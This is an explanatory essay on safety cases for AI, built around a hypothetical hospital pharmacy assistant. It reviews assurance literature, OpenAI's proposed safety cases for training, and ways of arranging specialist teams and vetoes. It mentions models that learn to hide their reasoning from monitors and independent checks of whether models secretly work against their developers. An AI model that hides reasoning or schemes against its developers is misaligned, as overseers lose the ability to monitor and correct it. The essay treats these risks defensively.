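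Connected cases seem the best choice for the pharmacy. They need little more than the list and someone to maintain it, and with them the safety pharmacist would have received the vendor's announcement within an hour. The specialists could review each other's cases once to find entries missing from the list, as in the security-informed approach. A small company where the same two people handle everything might find one combined case easier, because those two would have to agree on every change anyway.

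### Why AI makes assurance harder

Traditional safety cases work best for systems with a full specification and predictable behaviour. Lee and colleagues argue that AI undermines this approach because developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. Testers also often have no agreed correct answer, so they compare the AI system with the people or software it replaces. They can then claim that it is "no worse than before", although the old arrangement may never have been certified. If the pharmacy's earlier paper system injured ten patients a year, an assistant that injures nine is an improvement but not necessarily safe.

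Lee and colleagues classify claims, arguments and evidence for AI and provide templates that developers can reuse. They also describe software that would update a safety case after each round of tests, and tools for checking cases and storing approved versions. This could help a hospital whose vendor changes models often, but software can flag an affected claim only if an analyst has linked it to the assumption that changed. Their worked example is an AI system that evaluates government tenders, so it shows how to use the templates but provides little evidence of how well they work where mistakes injure people.

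Bloomfield and Rushby approach the problem through dependability. As Zhao summarises their work, the designers of a high-risk system should surround a hard-to-explain AI component with several layers of protection, monitoring during operation, and simpler parts whose behaviour engineers can justify, rather than concentrate their trust in that component. The assurance case should cover the whole system in its actual setting. An argument that "the AI is safe" is too abstract, because a model that is safe for drafting letters may be dangerous in a pharmacy.

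This approach would reduce the damage from the vendor's vulnerability. Suppose the pharmacy adds ordinary software that compares each proposal with the original prescription and stops 90 percent of the wrong doses from the replacement model. The pharmacist and the existing dose check still miss 20 percent of the rest:

0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0004.

That is four times the permitted rate, so the claim would still fail, but wrong doses would drop from four a day to fewer than one every two days. Such a guard is easy to build when the prescription is in a standard electronic form and the software only has to compare two numbers. A guard that checks whether a nurse's message is a genuine request would have to interpret language, and might need its own AI model.

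Standards don't yet settle how to argue for safety and security together. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, contains no requirements, because technical reports only provide information. It covers AI inside safety functions, non-AI safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. It discusses malicious inputs as one of several problems for AI in these roles. The standards bodies have been working on a successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with a part on requirements. Even those requirements would bind a vendor only if a law or contract referred to them, so a hospital that wants one hour's notice of a vulnerability should put that in the contract.

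### OpenAI's safety cases for training

AI developers have begun to apply the idea to their own work. In a statement of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for those attempts that score well.) OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

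The documentation should cover alignment training, which makes harmful behaviour less likely; containment, which limits what a model can reach; and monitoring, which detects what the other two fail to prevent. If developers base their assurance argument on all three together, no single protection has to be perfect.

A safety case can't treat protections as independent. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI wants to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score it. Otherwise, training could teach the model to conceal the reasoning that monitors rely on. A safety case with separate chapters on training and monitoring could easily miss this dependency.

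*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI Issues Safety Rules for AI Training"), by 卜, also describes OpenAI's proposed rules for challenging a case. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report that the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new vulnerability might invalidate the case. The pharmacy needs the same kind of plan for its version label.

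According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese technology news report from IT之家, developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for instance to generate data or score other models. This resembles the safety pharmacist's review of orders the machine has already filled. In both cases, replacing the faulty model does not correct the results it has already produced.

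The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It relies more on containment and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls once a model has wider access. Developers therefore can't simply reuse a safety case for training at deployment, because even a strong argument that a model has no internet connection is of little use after the company gives it one.

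Outsiders will be able to check part of this work. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, and says their first assessments will complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage such behaviour and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

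In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the agreements fall short of the OpenAI chief executive's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if the information supports Apollo's conclusions. It may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Readers will therefore be unable to check some of the evidence, but they should be able to tell where it is missing.

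### Joint teams and agreed deliveries

An assurance case shows whose work each claim depends on, but someone still has to make sure that work arrives on time. Two articles in the 2020 issue of INCOSE's magazine suggest ways to organise this.

Scott Jackson recommends *integrated product teams* to stop specialists from keeping information to themselves. Each team is responsible for one part of the product and includes every specialist whose work directly affects that part. An aircraft project might have separate teams for the airframe, electronics and engines. Each team's leader has to get the specialists to share information and balance their priorities. Jackson wants each team to have only as many specialists as its part requires. If every team needs the same expertise, such as cost estimation, the project can set up one team to serve them all.

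In the pharmacy, one team could look after the assistant and another the dispensing machine. The safety pharmacist and the security officer would be on both teams, while the engineer who maintains the machine's motor would be only on the second. But the dose claim depends on the assistant and the machine together, so each team could assume that the other was looking after the version label.

David Endler proposes to close such gaps with a workshop, held by the lead systems engineer, in which all the specialists agree who will supply which results to whom. They start from a diagram in an older international standard, ISO 26702, that shows the main design steps on the left and the supporting studies on the right. Endler chose it because design engineers and loss specialists usually both accept it, and because few engineers will read a standard of more than 100 pages. The participants adapt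 the studies to their project and draw arrows between the two sides. Arrows to the right show what the loss specialists need from the designers and how rigorous it must be. Arrows to the left show how the specialists' findings will affect the design.

A workshop at the hospital might produce these agreements:

| Supplier | Result | Recipient | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | A list of everyone who can change the model or the dose table | Security officer | Finds ways to misuse that access |
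| Safety pharmacist | The drugs for which a wrong dose does the most harm | Security officer and developers | Decide what to protect first |
| Security officer | Notice of any doubt about which model is running | Safety pharmacist | Suspends the dose claim |
| Pharmacy manager | The number of orders staff can fill by hand | Everyone who may stop the assistant | Judge whether stopping it is safe |

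The lead engineer checks that the agreements fit the project's other limits and keeps the diagram under version control, so that nobody changes it without the others knowing. Endler has found it very effective to print the diagram as a large poster for the offices.

The evidence that either arrangement reduces losses is weak, because both articles rely on professional experience. Jackson quotes the opinion of a 2000 project management paper that integrated teams are "a cornerstone to success", but he himself claims only that a joint team makes conflicts and overlaps less likely. Endler mentions Australia's Collins-class submarines as an example of poor reliability and related qualities, which shows that the problem can be serious but not that a workshop would have prevented it.

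The hospital could collect some evidence of its own by sending the security officer a fictitious vulnerability report before and after the workshop, and measuring how long the information takes to reach the safety pharmacist each time. A fall from nine days to one hour would show that the workshop had sped up communication that the dose claim depends on, though it would not prove that fewer patients come to harm.

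### One decision-maker or several vetoes

Even well-informed specialists may disagree about what to do. While the security officer investigates the vendor's announcement, the hospital has to decide whether to keep the assistant running. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that somebody has replaced the model, in which case four patients a day would receive a wrong dose and one in four of them would come to harm. The expected harm from running the assistant for another day is

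0.02 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.02 patients.

Suppose also that the delays harm one patient in every 50 days of dispensing by hand, which is also an average of 0.02 patients per day. The two options are then equally bad, and the decision depends on whether the chance of a replacement is really 2 percent. After considering the evidence, the security officer may think it is 5 percent and want to stop the assistant, while the safety pharmacist, who has seen what happens when antibiotics arrive late, may want to keep it running.

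A single decision-maker, such as the chief pharmacist, can settle the matter quickly, and everyone knows who is responsible. Jackson and Endler both lean towards this arrangement. Jackson makes the project manager primarily responsible for cooperation, and Endler expects the lead systems engineer to resolve conflicting requirements. But managers also have deadlines and budgets, so a chief pharmacist with a long queue of orders has a reason to believe the lower estimate.

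OpenAI's proposal gives more power to people who object. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a serious flaw 30 percent of the time. If any one of them can veto a run and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the flaw with probability

0.3³ = 0.027,

or about 3 percent. But if each reviewer also wrongly rejects 5 percent of acceptable runs, at least one of them will block such a run with probability

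1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percent. Independence is also doubtful when all three read the same document. If the safety case wrongly assumes that the version label is reliable, they may all approve it for the same reason. A dissent report could help more than a fourth reviewer, because its writer has to look for such assumptions. The writer needs protection too, since an employee whose next promotion depends on the training team may not look very hard.

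IT之家 reports that OpenAI also wants the senior leaders in charge of a training run to be accountable for its safety case, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but also to make it look better than it is. Independent reviewers and outside assessors are the main safeguard against that.

A veto, like OpenAI's rule about pausing after 30 minutes of doubt, suits a training run better than a pharmacy. The hospital could therefore treat stopping and restarting differently. Either specialist could immediately put the assistant into its restricted mode, where it handles only repeat orders. Shutting it down would first require the chief pharmacist to confirm that the staff can fill the urgent orders by hand. She should decide within the hour, because the restricted mode may not help much if somebody has replaced the model.

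Both specialists would need to agree before the hospital returned to normal service. If they couldn't agree, the chief pharmacist could overrule one of them, but she would have to write down the objection and her reasons and send both to the hospital's board the same day. The specialists should report to someone other than the manager of the assistant project, so that objecting doesn't put their jobs at risk.
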